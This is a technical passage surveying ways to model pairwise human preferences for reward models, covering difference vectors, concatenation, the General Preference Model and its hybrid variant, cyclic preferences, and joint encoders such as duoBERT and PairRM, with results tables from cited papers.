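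Even a win for C doesn't fully determine the weights. The weights (1, 2, −5) also give both A and C a margin of exactly 2, and they describe someone who likes correctness, likes length even more and strongly dislikes lists. A third comparison, between two answers that differ only in list use, would rule out these weights if the annotator were indifferent to lists.

Identifying the weights of three features requires three linearly independent difference vectors. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) gives the general requirement for identifying a linear Bradley-Terry reward, which is that the feature differences must span the whole feature space. It calls this "the usual full-rank condition" and credits it to *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023), which bounds the error in the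 learned weights using a measure built from the comparisons. If v is the error in the weights, its squared size under this measure is roughly the average of (v · δ)² over the compared pairs, plus a small correction. For the two pairs in the table, an error in the direction (1, −2, 5) has size zero apart from the correction, because it changes neither margin. A bound of this kind covers comparisons like those in the data but guarantees almost nothing about pairs that differ in new ways.

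The multi-objective paper also considers choices that depend on several hidden objectives. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the comparisons equally well, no matter how many pairs annotators label. With two, we can recover both objectives from the comparisons but can't tell which is which.

Developers can at least choose informative pairs to label. Labels from people cost much more than extra responses from a model, so *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) proposes generating many responses to each prompt and paying for labels only on the most informative pairs. The measure of information depends on how a pair's predicted margin would shift if the model's parameters changed. For a linear score, that sensitivity is proportional to the difference vector, so a pair like C and D is more informative than another pair that resembles A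 and B. The paper derives the measure for direct preference optimization. In experiments on film reviews and on Anthropic-HH, choosing pairs this way required fewer labels than common selection methods.

### The same freedom in models with thousands of features

Wojtowicz and colleagues used difference vectors with 4,096 entries and asked each participant for 20 choices. Twenty difference vectors can span at most 20 directions, which leaves at least 4,076 in which the choices don't constrain the weights. The team restricted the weights to ten directions with readable names, such as "privacy" for moral dilemmas or "emotional depth" for films. Accuracy on held-out choices was higher than with ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for the dilemmas and 6.8 for the films.

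Part of the gain from using named directions seems to come from ignoring directions in which the options barely differ. The team also used a standard statistical procedure to find the ten directions along which the options varied most. These unnamed directions did about as well as the named ones on films and somewhat worse on dilemmas.

Full-size reward models have the same freedom, although they also learn their features. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on data like their training data. The models diverged on other data, and those whose initial training had used different random seeds disagreed more than those that shared a seed. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same preference labels, starting from the same two-billion-parameter model. The variance of the ten scores for a single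 response averaged above 4 in each of four test categories. Constant shifts between the models would be harmless, but the paper found that they couldn't account for the disagreement. Anyone who explains a verdict from the weights of one trained model should expect the weights of an equally accurate model to support a different explanation.

### An interaction that subtraction erases

More pairs can't fix every problem with difference vectors. Suppose extra length helps a correct answer by adding useful detail but hurts a wrong one by adding errors. Take two comparisons, with correctness and length as the only features.

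| Comparison | First answer | Second answer | Difference | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | (1, 3) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | First |
| Both wrong | (0, 3) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | Second |

The two comparisons have the same difference vector but opposite winners. Correctness determines whether length is good or bad, but both responses in each pair have the same correctness, so subtraction removes it. A model that receives only (0, 2) can't get both comparisons right, however large it is. If the two cases are equally common, the best it can do is give each response a 50% chance of winning.

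Adding a third feature, correctness times length, before subtracting fixes this problem. The correct answers become (1, 3, 3) and (1, 1, 1), with a difference of (0, 2, 2). The wrong ones become (0, 3, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with a difference of (0, 2, 0). Weights of 0, −1 and 2 now give margins of 2 and −2, so a plain weighted sum predicts both winners.

The multiplication has to come before the subtraction. Subtracting first and then multiplying the entries gives 0 × 2 = 0 in both cases, so the product adds no information. In general, any nonlinear step that combines features must be applied to each response's vector before subtracting.

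Herbrich and colleagues built this order into their method. Their toy experiment gave each point two features between 0 and 1 and a true value of 10(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5), so raising x₁ helps when x₂ is above 0.5 and hurts when it is below. They used a kernel, a function K that computes dot products in a larger feature space without listing the features. Theirs included the product of x₁ and x₂. The dot product between two pairs' differences in that larger space is

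K(a, c) − K(a, d) − K(b, c) + K(b, d),

where a and b form one pair and c and d form the other. Each call to K takes whole objects, so the products exist before the subtraction. Applying K to the raw differences a − b and c − d would have brought back the problem in the table.

DirectRanker and reward models also compute features for each response before they subtract, so they can learn the product if it helps fit the data. A linear model on top of a fixed embedding can use the product only if the embedding already contains something close to it. Concatenation keeps the information in either case because it keeps both vectors. But adding products increases the number of weights to estimate from the comparisons. Three features have three pairwise products, so the number of weights doubles from three to six.

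Prompt features also cancel in the subtraction, because both responses share them. For example, a feature that marks a prompt as coming from Reddit has no effect on the margin, and a model with only that feature and a humor feature must give humor the same weight for every prompt. Adding the product of the two features, again computed before subtracting, lets the weight on humor depend on whether the prompt came from Reddit.

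### When dropping the prompt's contribution helps

The loss of whatever two responses share can also be useful. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, studied developers who already have a numerical score for each response, perhaps from human ratings or an automatic checker, and can decide for themselves whether to learn from the scores or from their differences. In what they call value regression, a model f predicts each score directly and training minimizes the average of

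(f(x, a) − r(x, a))²,

where a is a response to prompt x and r is its observed score. In value-difference regression, training compares two responses to the same prompt and minimizes the average of

((f(x, a) − f(x, a′)) − (r(x, a) − r(x, a′)))².

Lee and colleagues assume that the true score is the sum of a part f* that the model can learn and an offset b(x) that depends only on the prompt. Value regression has to fit the offset too, and if the model can't express it, trying to fit it distorts the weights on the response features. Value-difference regression avoids this because b(x) cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's, just as a prompt's offset cancels from a Bradley-Terry margin. So the error bound for value regression has a term for the part of the scores that the model can't express, which the bound for value-difference regression lacks.

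Differencing can make estimates of feature weights less precise, depending on how the features vary. Lee and colleagues give an example with a single prompt in which a feature equals 2 for a small share of responses and 1 for all the others. If that share is 1%, only about 2% of random pairs differ on the feature, and the remaining pairs carry no information about its weight. Value regression can learn the weight from every response if the score is exactly the weight times the feature, with nothing added. In their opposite example, the feature belongs to a rare kind of prompt. Differencing removes this feature, so it avoids having to estimate the weight from few cases, as value regression must.

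Lee and colleagues simulated the trade-off between the two effects. Each of 200 prompts had eight scored responses, and a response's true quality depended on which of two groups it belonged to. Most sampled responses came from the group that the prompt favored, and a pair was informative about quality only if its two responses came from different groups. The simulation varied the share of responses from the other group and the size of the prompt offset, with the typical size of the true signal set to 1. It measured regret, the gap in true reward between the best response and the one the learned model picks. The table gives the regret of value regression minus that of value-difference regression, so a positive number means differencing did better.

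| Share from the other group | No offset | Offset of 0.5 | Offset of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.8390 | −0.8154 | −0.5686 |
| 2% | −0.0040 | +0.0188 | +0.2485 |
| 10% | −0.0007 | +0.0157 | +0.1978 |
| 50% | −0.0001 | +0.0002 | +0.0045 |

In every row but the top one, differencing does slightly worse than the other method when there is no offset and much better when the offset is large. In the top row, no pair spans both groups, so differencing can't learn which group is better and does much worse at every offset. The team also tried mixing the two objectives, choosing the mix that best predicted score differences on held-out prompts. This did nearly as well as the better method in every row except the top one, where the held-out differences also lacked information about which group is better.

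The team then compared the methods on language model responses. They collected 1,000 prompts, generated 1,000 responses to each with a small Llama model and represented every response by an embedding of 3,072 numbers. Three existing reward models each provided a separate set of scores. The team used both methods to fit linear scorers on 800 prompts, with between 2 and 512 scored responses per prompt, and then to pick one response out of 1,000 for each of the other 200 prompts. With 64 or more scored responses per prompt, differencing had significantly lower regret under all three reward models. With 512, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%.

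Few preference datasets have anything like 64 responses per prompt, and the scores in this experiment came from models rather than people. The differences were also exact numbers, which carry more information than a label showing only which response won. A developer with only preference labels can't use value regression, which needs scores. They get the cancellation automatically, and uninformative pairs presumably weaken their training signal too, though Lee and colleagues leave open whether their tradeoff applies to the Bradley-Terry model.

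They did run one experiment with one-bit labels, in which scorers guided a language model's step-by-step search for solutions to 100 competition mathematics problems. With scorers trained on which of two steps was better, the search found 16 correct answers using a linear scorer and 13 using a small neural network. With scorers trained on the numerical values, it found 15 and 10, respectively. Each method was run only once, so differences of one and three problems could easily be due to chance.

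## Concatenating or multiplying the two vectors

Concatenation places the vectors of A and B end to end in one input, so it keeps the information that subtraction discards. In the earlier example with correctness and length, the pair of correct answers becomes (1, 3, 1, 1) and the pair of wrong answers becomes (0, 3, 0, 1), so a model can tell the pairs apart. But nothing in the input shows that the two halves are interchangeable, so the model has to learn from examples that a feature helps the first response exactly as much as it helps the second.

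### A linear model gains nothing from the longer input

Write a and b for the feature vectors of A and B. A linear classifier on the concatenation has one set of weights for each half, u and v, and a constant c:

m(A, B) = u · a + v · b + c.

In the other order the margin is m(B, A) = u · b + v · a + c, which favors B when it is positive. To average over both orders, a developer therefore reverses the sign of the second margin:

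½[m(A, B) − m(B, A)] = ½[u · a + v · b − u · b − v · a] = ½(u − v) · (a − b).

The constant cancels, and the result is a linear classifier on the difference vector, with weights ½(u − v).

The rest of the original margin is ½(u + v) · (a + b) + c. It depends on the sum of the two vectors, so it is the same in both orders and favors or penalizes whichever response comes first. An annotator who tends to pick the first response when both are long would produce a term like this, which reflects the annotator's habit rather than which response is better.

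In the earlier example, A is (1, 1, 0) and B is (0, 3, 1) for correctness, length in hundreds of words and list use. Let u be (1.2, −0.4, 0), v be (−0.8, 0.6, 0) and c be 0. With A first, the margin is 2.6 and A has a 93% chance of winning. With B first, the margin is −1.4 and A has an 80% chance. A's margin averaged over the two orders is 2, the same as the weights (1, −0.5, 0) give on the difference vector. Averaging the two probabilities gives 87% rather than the 88% from the averaged margin, but the two methods always pick the same winner.

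Developers can also deal with order during training by including every pair twice, once in each order, with the label flipped in the second copy. Replacing the weights (u, v, c) with (−v, −u, −c) then leaves the total loss unchanged, because each pair gets the loss its reversed copy had before. The logistic loss is convex, so the weights halfway between these two settings give a loss no higher than either. Those weights are ½(u − v) for the first half of the concatenation, −½(u − v) for the second and 0 for the constant, so they define a classifier on the difference. The best linear classifier on the concatenation therefore can't have a lower loss on the mirrored data than the best one on the difference.

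### What happened on real preference data

Movva and colleagues predicted preference labels with logistic regression on the difference between two embeddings of 1,536 numbers each. They also tried concatenating the embeddings and report that this did worse, but give no figure. The team had randomly swapped A and B beforehand, so the data contained no position bias to learn. Concatenation probably did worse because it doubled the number of weights to 3,072, and the extra weights could only fit noise.

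They also tested whether it helps to embed the prompt along with each response. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a model assigns a higher margin to a random pair that A won than to a random pair that A lost. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The last column shows results for a reward model that the team fine-tuned from a three-billion-parameter language model.

| Dataset | Response only | Prompt and response | Fine-tuned reward model |
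|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.712 | 0.713 | 0.716 |
| Community Alignment | 0.711 | 0.715 | 0.769 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.647 | 0.645 | 0.789 |
| PRISM | 0.674 | 0.687 | 0.722 |
| Reddit | 0.770 | 0.762 | 0.833 |

Adding the prompt helped a little on three datasets and hurt a little on two. Movva and colleagues suggest that responses often give the prompt away, as when an answer begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000". The gap to the reward model is much larger, especially on HH-RLHF, even though a reward model only subtracts one score from the other. On these datasets, learning better features seems to matter more than finding a cleverer way to combine fixed ones. (The team's sparse features, computed from the same differences, lose some further accuracy.)

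### Forcing antisymmetry on a nonlinear model

A neural network on the concatenation can learn patterns that a linear classifier can't. For example, correctness might count for more when both responses are long, because the reader has invested more time. But the network may also learn to favor a position, and training on both orders only discourages this. A developer who wants a guarantee can run the network f twice and subtract:

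m(A, B) = f(A, B) − f(B, A).

Swapping A and B now reverses the sign whatever f has learned. The construction can still represent any antisymmetric margin, since setting f to half of that margin reproduces it. It runs f twice as many times, but f can be a small network that works on stored embeddings, so the large language model still processes each response only once.

Write q for correctness and n for length. If f(A, B) = q_A(n_A + n_B), the margin is

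(q_A − q_B)(n_A + n_B) = (q_A n_A − q_B n_B) + (q_A n_B − n_A q_B).

The first bracket is a difference of scores, with each score equal to correctness times length. Each term in the second bracket multiplies a feature of one response by a different feature of the other, so the second bracket is not a difference of scores. Differences of scores always add up to 0 around a loop from A to B to C and back to A, but with (q, n) equal to (1, 1), (0, 3) and (0, 1) for the three responses, the second bracket adds up to 3 + 0 − 1 = 2.

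### Combinations that can't name the winner

Two other common ways to combine vectors are the absolute difference, |a − b|, and the elementwise product, which multiplies each entry of a by the corresponding entry of b. For A and B in the running example, they are (1, 2, 1) and (0, 3, 0). Both stay the same when A and B trade places, so a model that receives only these numbers must give the first response the same chance of winning in either order, and its predictions are consistent only if that chance is 50%.

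Symmetric combinations lose both the order of the responses and the information about which features belong to the same response. A wrong 100-word answer without a list, paired with a correct 300-word answer with a list, produces the same two vectors as the original pair. In the new pair, correctness and brevity favor different responses, whereas in the original pair both favor A. Symmetric combinations may still help predict whether a contest will be close. They can also be useful alongside a signed difference, because the product of a symmetric quantity and an antisymmetric one is antisymmetric, as in the example with correctness and total length.

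Symmetric combinations make more sense for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, trained an embedding model on about a million sentence pairs with labels for whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. During training, a linear classifier predicted the label from some combination of the two embeddings, u and v. The researchers then discarded the classifier and measured how well the cosine similarity of the embeddings matched people's ratings of sentence similarity. The table gives the rank correlation, multiplied by 100.

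| Input to the classifier during training | Correlation |
|---|---|
| u, v | 66.04 |
| \|u − v\| | 69.78 |
| u × v, elementwise | 70.54 |
| \|u − v\|, u × v | 78.37 |
| u, v, u × v | 77.44 |
| u, v, \|u − v\| | 80.78 |
| u, v, \|u − v\|, u × v | 80.44 |

Plain concatenation performed worst, and adding the absolute difference to it raised the correlation by almost 15 points. A linear classifier on the concatenation adds up one contribution from each sentence, so it can't measure whether the two sentences match. This ranking of methods shouldn't be applied to preferences, where the goal is to identify the better response instead of measuring similarity. The difference between two responses' scores is a sum of one contribution from each response, which a linear classifier on the concatenation can compute.

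### The General Preference Model

The General Preference Model is built from the cross-term in the example above, q_A n_B − n_A q_B. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces correctness and length with learned features. The model computes a margin in four steps.

1. A language model processes the prompt and one response, and an added layer turns its final internal state into 2k numbers, arranged in k pairs. The layer rescales the whole vector to length 1.
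2. Each pair (a₁, a₂) from response A rotates by 90 degrees to become (−a₂, a₁).
3. The dot product of the rotated pair with B's pair (b₁, b₂) is a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.
4. A second added layer, which receives only the prompt, gives each of the k pairs a weight of zero or more. The margin is the weighted sum of the k products.

The rotation makes the result antisymmetric, so swapping A and B gives b₁a₂ − b₂a₁, the negative of the original. Without the rotation, step 3 would give a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, which measures how similar the two vectors are and is the same in both orders.

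The Bradley-Terry model is a special case in which each vector is one pair of numbers. If A's vector is (r(A), 1) and B's is (r(B), 1), the product is r(A) × 1 − 1 × r(B), the difference of two scores. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 rules out this exact case but still allows a close approximation. For vectors of length 1 in a plane, the product is the sine of the counterclockwise angle from A to B. If all the responses lie on a short arc, the sine is almost equal to the angle, so a response's position on the arc works as a score.

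When the responses spread around the whole circle, they can form a cycle. Suppose three of them sit 120 degrees apart.

| Response | Angle | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | (1, 0) |
| B | 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| C | 240° | (−0.5, −0.87) |

A's margin over B is 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87. B's margin over C is (−0.5) × (−0.87) − 0.87 × (−0.5) = 0.87, and C's margin over A is (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87. With a weight of 1, each response beats the next with probability 0.70. A weight of 0.8 lowers each margin to log 2 and each probability to 2/3, which reproduces the cycle that no three scores can fit.

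At a weight of 1, vectors of length 1 keep every margin between −1 and 1, so no response could have more than a 73% chance of winning. The team divides the margin by 0.1 in the training loss, which widens the range to between −10 and 10.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the model can reproduce any antisymmetric table of margins between K responses if each response's vector has 2K numbers. In their construction, the first K entries are 0 except for a 1 in the response's own position, and the other K are half the margins by which each response beats it. Pairing each entry in the first half with its counterpart in the second then recovers every margin in the table. But this construction puts the known margins directly into the vectors. A trained model has to compute its vectors from text, and those in the paper have only two to eight numbers.

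Like scoring each response separately, the method takes little compute, because the language model runs once per response and each comparison then takes only a few multiplications.

### Perfect scores on cycles, smaller gains elsewhere

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on cycles using UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They created cycles by changing the criterion from one pair to the next, which produced four datasets of 216 to 363 instances each. The General Preference Model scored 100% on all four, while a Bradley-Terry model scored 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%.

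The paper's abstract compares the Bradley-Terry results to random guessing, which is a little unfair because a ranking of three responses can agree with at most two of the three results in a cycle. The highest possible score is therefore 66.7%, and three of the four scores come close to it. The test pairs also came from the same dataset as the training pairs, and the models trained for 50 passes over very little data. The experiment confirms that the model can represent cycles, but it provides little evidence that the model can predict a cycle among responses to a new prompt, or that people's preferences often form one.

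The same team trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench. With a two-billion-parameter Gemma base model, Bradley-Terry averaged 74.85, and the General Preference Model averaged between 80.33 and 82.29, depending on the length of its vectors. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, Bradley-Terry averaged 90.56, and the General Preference Model averaged between 91.37 and 91.90. Most of the improvement came from the chat categories. The best Gemma version of the General Preference Model scored 79.61 on ordinary chat, compared with 67.32 for Bradley-Terry, but its safety score was slightly lower, at 85.27 compared with 85.68.

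Cycles can't explain these gains, because RewardBench compares one preferred response with one rejected response per prompt. The prompt-dependent weights and the rescaling to length 1 don't explain them either, because a Gemma version with two numbers per response and neither feature still averaged 80.98. Some other difference in how the two models train must be responsible, and the paper doesn't isolate it.

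A later comparison suggests that the advantage may not be robust. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of model on a similar dataset, with the same two base models. They tested the trained models on RewardBench 2, where the task is usually to find the best of four responses.

| Model | Gemma, 2 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
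| General Preference Model, 2 numbers | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| General Preference Model, 4 numbers | 56.40 | 69.69 |
| Hybrid, 2 numbers and a score | 57.63 | 70.95 |
| Hybrid, 4 numbers and a score | 57.12 | 70.67 |

The General Preference Model is about level with Bradley-Terry here. The hybrid, which is Huang and colleagues' own proposal, is slightly ahead of both.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

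The hybrid addresses a geometric problem. With one pair of numbers per response, no response can beat all three members of a cycle. A response beats exactly those that lie within half a turn counterclockwise of it, so the three losers would all have to lie in one half of the circle. But responses in one half of a circle have a consistent order, so they can't form a cycle. With two or more pairs of numbers, a response can beat every member of some cycles, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed vector length, there are cycles for which this is impossible.

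Their solution is to add an ordinary score:

m(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + product(A, B),

where the product is the General Preference Model's margin. A high enough score lets a response beat every member of a cycle without disturbing the cycle itself.

This formula is based on a theorem from game theory that any antisymmetric margin splits in exactly one way into a ranking part and a cyclic part. A response's strength is its average margin against all the responses, including itself. The ranking part is the difference between two responses' strengths, and the cyclic part is the rest of the margin. Suppose A beats B by 2, B beats C by 1, and A and C tie. Their strengths are then 2/3 for A and −1/3 for both B and C.

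| Comparison | Margin | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C over A | 0 | −1 | 1 |

These margins are the sum of a ranking that puts A one point above the other two and an even cycle of strength 1. C and A draw because A's advantage in the ranking cancels C's equal advantage in the cycle.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on sets of four responses from UltraFeedback, with three in a cycle and a fourth that beats them all. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75%, which a model can reach by ranking the overall winner first and guessing on the three pairs in the cycle. It then climbed toward 100% as the models learned the cycle. The hybrid reached 75% sooner than a General Preference Model with four numbers and ended with higher accuracy. With only two numbers, the General Preference Model never learned the cycle, as expected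 from the geometry.

The separation is less clear on ordinary preference data. The product contains no ranking only if the vectors average to zero. In a trained Gemma hybrid, the average vector was about (0.13, −0.51), roughly half the length of a single response's vector. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the supposedly cyclic part may therefore carry some of the ranking. A large product could reflect an ordinary difference in quality rather than cyclic preferences.

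The hybrid's lead on RewardBench 2, 1.23 points for Gemma and 0.85 for Llama, is also hard to interpret. Removing individual components of the hybrid changed its average by between −1.14 and +0.58 points, and for the larger Llama version, two of the three removals raised it. The paper emphasizes the hybrid's results on prompts with several equally good answers, where the Llama version scored 74.51 and Bradley-Terry scored 73.53. All the scores in that category are multiples of 1/102, so the improvement appears to be a single item.

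### Training language models on products

A product is computed from two responses, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each one. To get that number, Zhang and colleagues average a response's margins against other responses that the model wrote for the same prompt. The average can differ from a fixed score because it depends on which other responses are included. In the even three-way cycle, however, every response wins once and loses once by the same amount, so all three averages are 0 and training treats the responses as equally good.

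On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with reference answers, this training raised the win rate but made the answers longer. After three rounds with the smaller preference model, the win rate was 48.25%, compared with 44.20% for training on Bradley-Terry scores. Average length grew from 2,151 to 2,582 tokens, and the length-adjusted win rate was lower, at 37.74% compared with 42.21%.

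Huang and colleagues change the weights of the two parts of their hybrid during training. In round t, the ranking part has weight 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part has weight 1 − 1/√t. The cyclic part's weight is therefore zero in the first round and only 0.42 in the third, the last one reported, when the ranking part's weight is 1.58. Most of the signal still comes from the ranking part, which is an ordinary score. With Gemma as the preference model, the schedule raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 1.75 points to 44.75%.

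*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the pairs of numbers separate for longer. The language model writes eight responses to each prompt. For each of three pairs of numbers, the algorithm averages a response's products against the other seven, then standardizes these averages across the eight responses before adding the three results. Standardizing prevents one pair from dominating the total just because its values are larger.

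The resulting model had a length-adjusted win rate of 56.51% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 41.92% for similar training on a Bradley-Terry score. Its answers were also shorter, at 1,600 tokens compared with 1,893. When the team standardized all three pairs together, the win rate fell to 52.34% and the length rose to 2,104 tokens. The algorithm also monitors how much each pair contributes to the variation among responses. If one pair's share grows too large, the algorithm reduces that pair's weight and strengthens the penalty for drifting from the original model. After five passes over the data, the win rate was 56.47% with this control and 47.82% without it.

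Cycles probably have little to do with this success. One pair of numbers is enough to represent a cycle, but the win rate was only 44.21% with one pair. It rose to 51.86% with two pairs and 56.51% with three, then declined slightly with more. The algorithm also averages over the competition before each update, which removes any even cycle. The benefit seems to come from having several scores that are hard to raise all at once.

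### Do the dimensions mean anything?

The margin is a sum of one contribution per pair of numbers, so if the pairs stood for separate qualities, these contributions could help explain a verdict. Zhang and colleagues suggest that different pairs might capture helpfulness, correctness and style. Umer and colleagues name three axes: helpfulness against verbosity, factual accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. Neither team reports testing these interpretations.

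Another reason for doubt is that preference labels can't determine which axes are meaningful. Suppose a model has two pairs of numbers, P and Q, with equal weights, where P tracks accuracy and Q tracks tone. If we replace them in every response with (P + Q)/√2 and (P − Q)/√2, each new pair mixes accuracy with tone, but the length of every vector and the margin of every comparison stay the same. The two versions therefore fit the labels equally well.

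This applies directly to Umer and colleagues' setup. Their paper describes weights that vary with the prompt, but its list of settings fixes every weight at 1. Because their algorithm standardizes each pair separately, mixing the pairs would change the training signal. Two preference models that agree on every comparison could therefore produce different language models when used for training.

Weights that vary from prompt to prompt would reduce this freedom, because mixing two pairs with different weights generally changes the margins. Even then, the individual numbers would have no meaning. Rotating a pair by the same angle in every response doesn't change any of the products, so only the angles between responses matter.

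The pairs in a particular trained model may still correspond to recognizable qualities, and the gains from adding a second and third pair suggest that the pairs aren't copies of one another. To check whether a pair represents a quality such as factual accuracy, a researcher could correct one error in each of many responses, see whether that pair changes more than the others, and repeat the test on a model trained from a different random seed.

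## Reading both responses together with a joint encoder

Subtraction, concatenation and multiplication combine two vectors that a model has computed separately. A joint encoder reads the prompt and both responses as one text, so the numbers it computes for a word in one response can depend on what the other contains. This helps with details that matter only because the other response differs there. But the verdict can change when the order of the responses is swapped, and the model must be run again for every new pair.

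### What goes in and what comes out

The input is the prompt, response A and response B, with marker tokens showing where each part begins. In a transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, every token has a vector, which each layer updates in a step called attention. For each token, the layer computes how relevant the other tokens are and mixes in information from the most relevant ones. Because A and B share an input, a token in one response can take in information from the corresponding place in the other.

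The direction of this flow depends on the model. In an encoder such as BERT, the vectors for A's tokens depend on B's tokens and vice versa. In a model built to generate text, each token's vector depends only on itself and the tokens before it. If A comes first, the vectors for A's tokens are the same whatever B contains, so only the vectors for B's tokens and any later tokens can reflect the comparison.

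The developer takes the final-layer vector of one token with access to the whole input, usually an opening marker in an encoder or the last token in a generative model. A small added layer turns that vector into a margin. Alternatively, the developer asks a language model to answer "A" or "B", sometimes after it writes out its reasons, and uses the probabilities of the two answers.

None of these outputs has to agree with a single ranking, so a joint encoder can represent a cyclic preference, but it can also produce one by mistake.

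### One wrong digit in a long derivation

Suppose A and B are 600-word derivations that differ in only one line, where A has 17 × 24 = 408 and B has 17 × 24 = 418.

An embedding of B summarizes all 600 words, so one wrong digit barely changes it. The two embeddings are nearly identical, and their difference vector is close to zero. Xie and colleagues found this problem with reasoning pairs.

In a joint encoder, attention can line up the two passages because the words around 418 and 408 match exactly, and only the middle digit differs. The model still has to compute which number is right (17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and the sum is 408), but it has to check only one line instead of dozens.

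A model that scores B alone also has the wrong digit in its input, so it could find the error by checking every line. Joint reading makes such errors easier to find, but this advantage should shrink when the responses share little text, as in two essays with different arguments.

### From document search to chatbot responses

Search engineers built joint encoders before reward modelers did. *Multi-Stage Document Ranking with BERT* (Nogueira, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes a three-stage search engine that ends with a joint encoder called duoBERT. A keyword search finds 1,000 candidate passages for a query, a model called monoBERT scores each passage separately, and duoBERT compares the top 50 in pairs. It reads the query and two passages together, with up to 62 tokens for the query and 223 for each passage, which together with four markers fill BERT's limit of 512. A one-layer network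 converts the opening marker's vector into the probability that the first passage is more relevant than the second. Each passage's final score is the sum of its probabilities of being more relevant than each of the other 49.

On one test collection, duoBERT's reordering raised a ranking measure from 34.8 to 36.9 out of 100. On a Microsoft collection of search questions, a similar measure rose from 36.5 to 37.0. The two models had the same training settings, but each of duoBERT's final scores combines 49 judgments, while each of monoBERT's comes from only one. Some of the gain may therefore come from averaging out errors rather than from reading the passages together.

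In the paper's example, the query is about what causes low liver enzymes. monoBERT ranked a passage about elevated liver enzymes first and the relevant passage, about reduced production, 47th. After duoBERT's comparisons, the relevant passage was first and the other seventh. Processing "reduced" and "elevated" together may have helped, though one chosen example can't establish that. duoBERT would not have received the relevant passage if monoBERT had ranked it four places lower.

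The design is still in use. *The Expando-Mono-Duo Design Pattern for Text Ranking with Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2021) replaces BERT with a model that outputs the word "true" or "false" for each pair. *H2CE* (2026) applies the same two stages to local search, where the second stage compares places on their text, distance, ratings and number of reviews.

In *LLM-Blender*, Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) brought joint encoding to chatbot responses. They wanted to pick the best of 11 models' answers to an instruction, and argued that such answers may differ by only a few words and still vary greatly in helpfulness. Their comparison model, PairRanker, is the basis of the released model PairRM. Its input has one marker for the prompt and one for each of the two candidates, A and B. A small network computes A's score from the vectors of the prompt's marker and A's marker, and does the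 same for B. The margin is the difference between the two scores.

This resembles a Bradley-Terry model, except that the encoding of A's marker also depends on B's text, so A can score 3 when paired with B and 1 when paired with C. PairRanker's original training labels came from automatic measures of how closely each candidate resembled a reference answer, not from human preferences.

The reward difference model in *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses human preferences to estimate how much better the preferred response is, so that training can give more weight to pairs with a clear winner. The model is Alpaca-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, with its last layer replaced by one that computes this margin from the final token's vector. Because that token comes after both responses, its vector can include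 information from both.

### Joint reading against separate scoring

The same team ran one of the cleaner tests of the two encodings. They trained a reward model and a reward difference model, both from Alpaca-7B, with the same settings and one pass over the same Anthropic-HH data.

| Model | Accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|
| Separate scores, one pass | 67.5% |
| Separate scores, three passes | 69.8% |
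| Joint, without extra penalties | 70.8% |
| Joint, with extra penalties | 71.5% |

(The penalties, described below, discourage order effects.) Two more passes over the data closed more than half of the four-point gap. Joint reading seems to have sped up learning, but the table doesn't show how much of its lead would remain if both models were trained until they stopped improving. Three graduate students compared 300 pairs of responses from language models trained with the two kinds of margin. They preferred the joint version in 45% of cases and the separate version in 39%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few cases.

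A comparison on images shows a similar gap. In *ReinDriveGen*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested models that judge how realistic the vehicles look in their generated driving videos. A pairwise model reached 95% accuracy on test pairs, while a model that scored each image separately reached 91%. Both used the same frozen image encoder. The pairwise model encodes each image separately and then concatenates the two vectors, so it isn't a full joint encoder, and the result is as much evidence for concatenation as for joint reading.

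The baseline in that test was also handicapped because its scores had to lie between 0 and 1, which capped its predicted probability at 73%. Training therefore kept adjusting the model on pairs it already ranked correctly. The labels were also synthetic, with no person choosing between the images. The team made the worse image in each pair by giving the video generator less guidance.

For text, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared three prompt formats while keeping the judge and the test pairs fixed. The judge scored one response at a time, scored both in one prompt, or read both and named the better one. For the two joint formats, the results were averaged over both orders of the responses. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for judges that answered without written reasoning, using the average of the possible answers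 weighted by their probabilities.

| Judge | One response at a time | Both scored together | Winner named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 87.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 79.3 | 76.8 | 68.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 72.1 | 71.0 | 59.1 |
| Prometheus 2, 7 billion | 75.2 | 70.8 | 48.8 |

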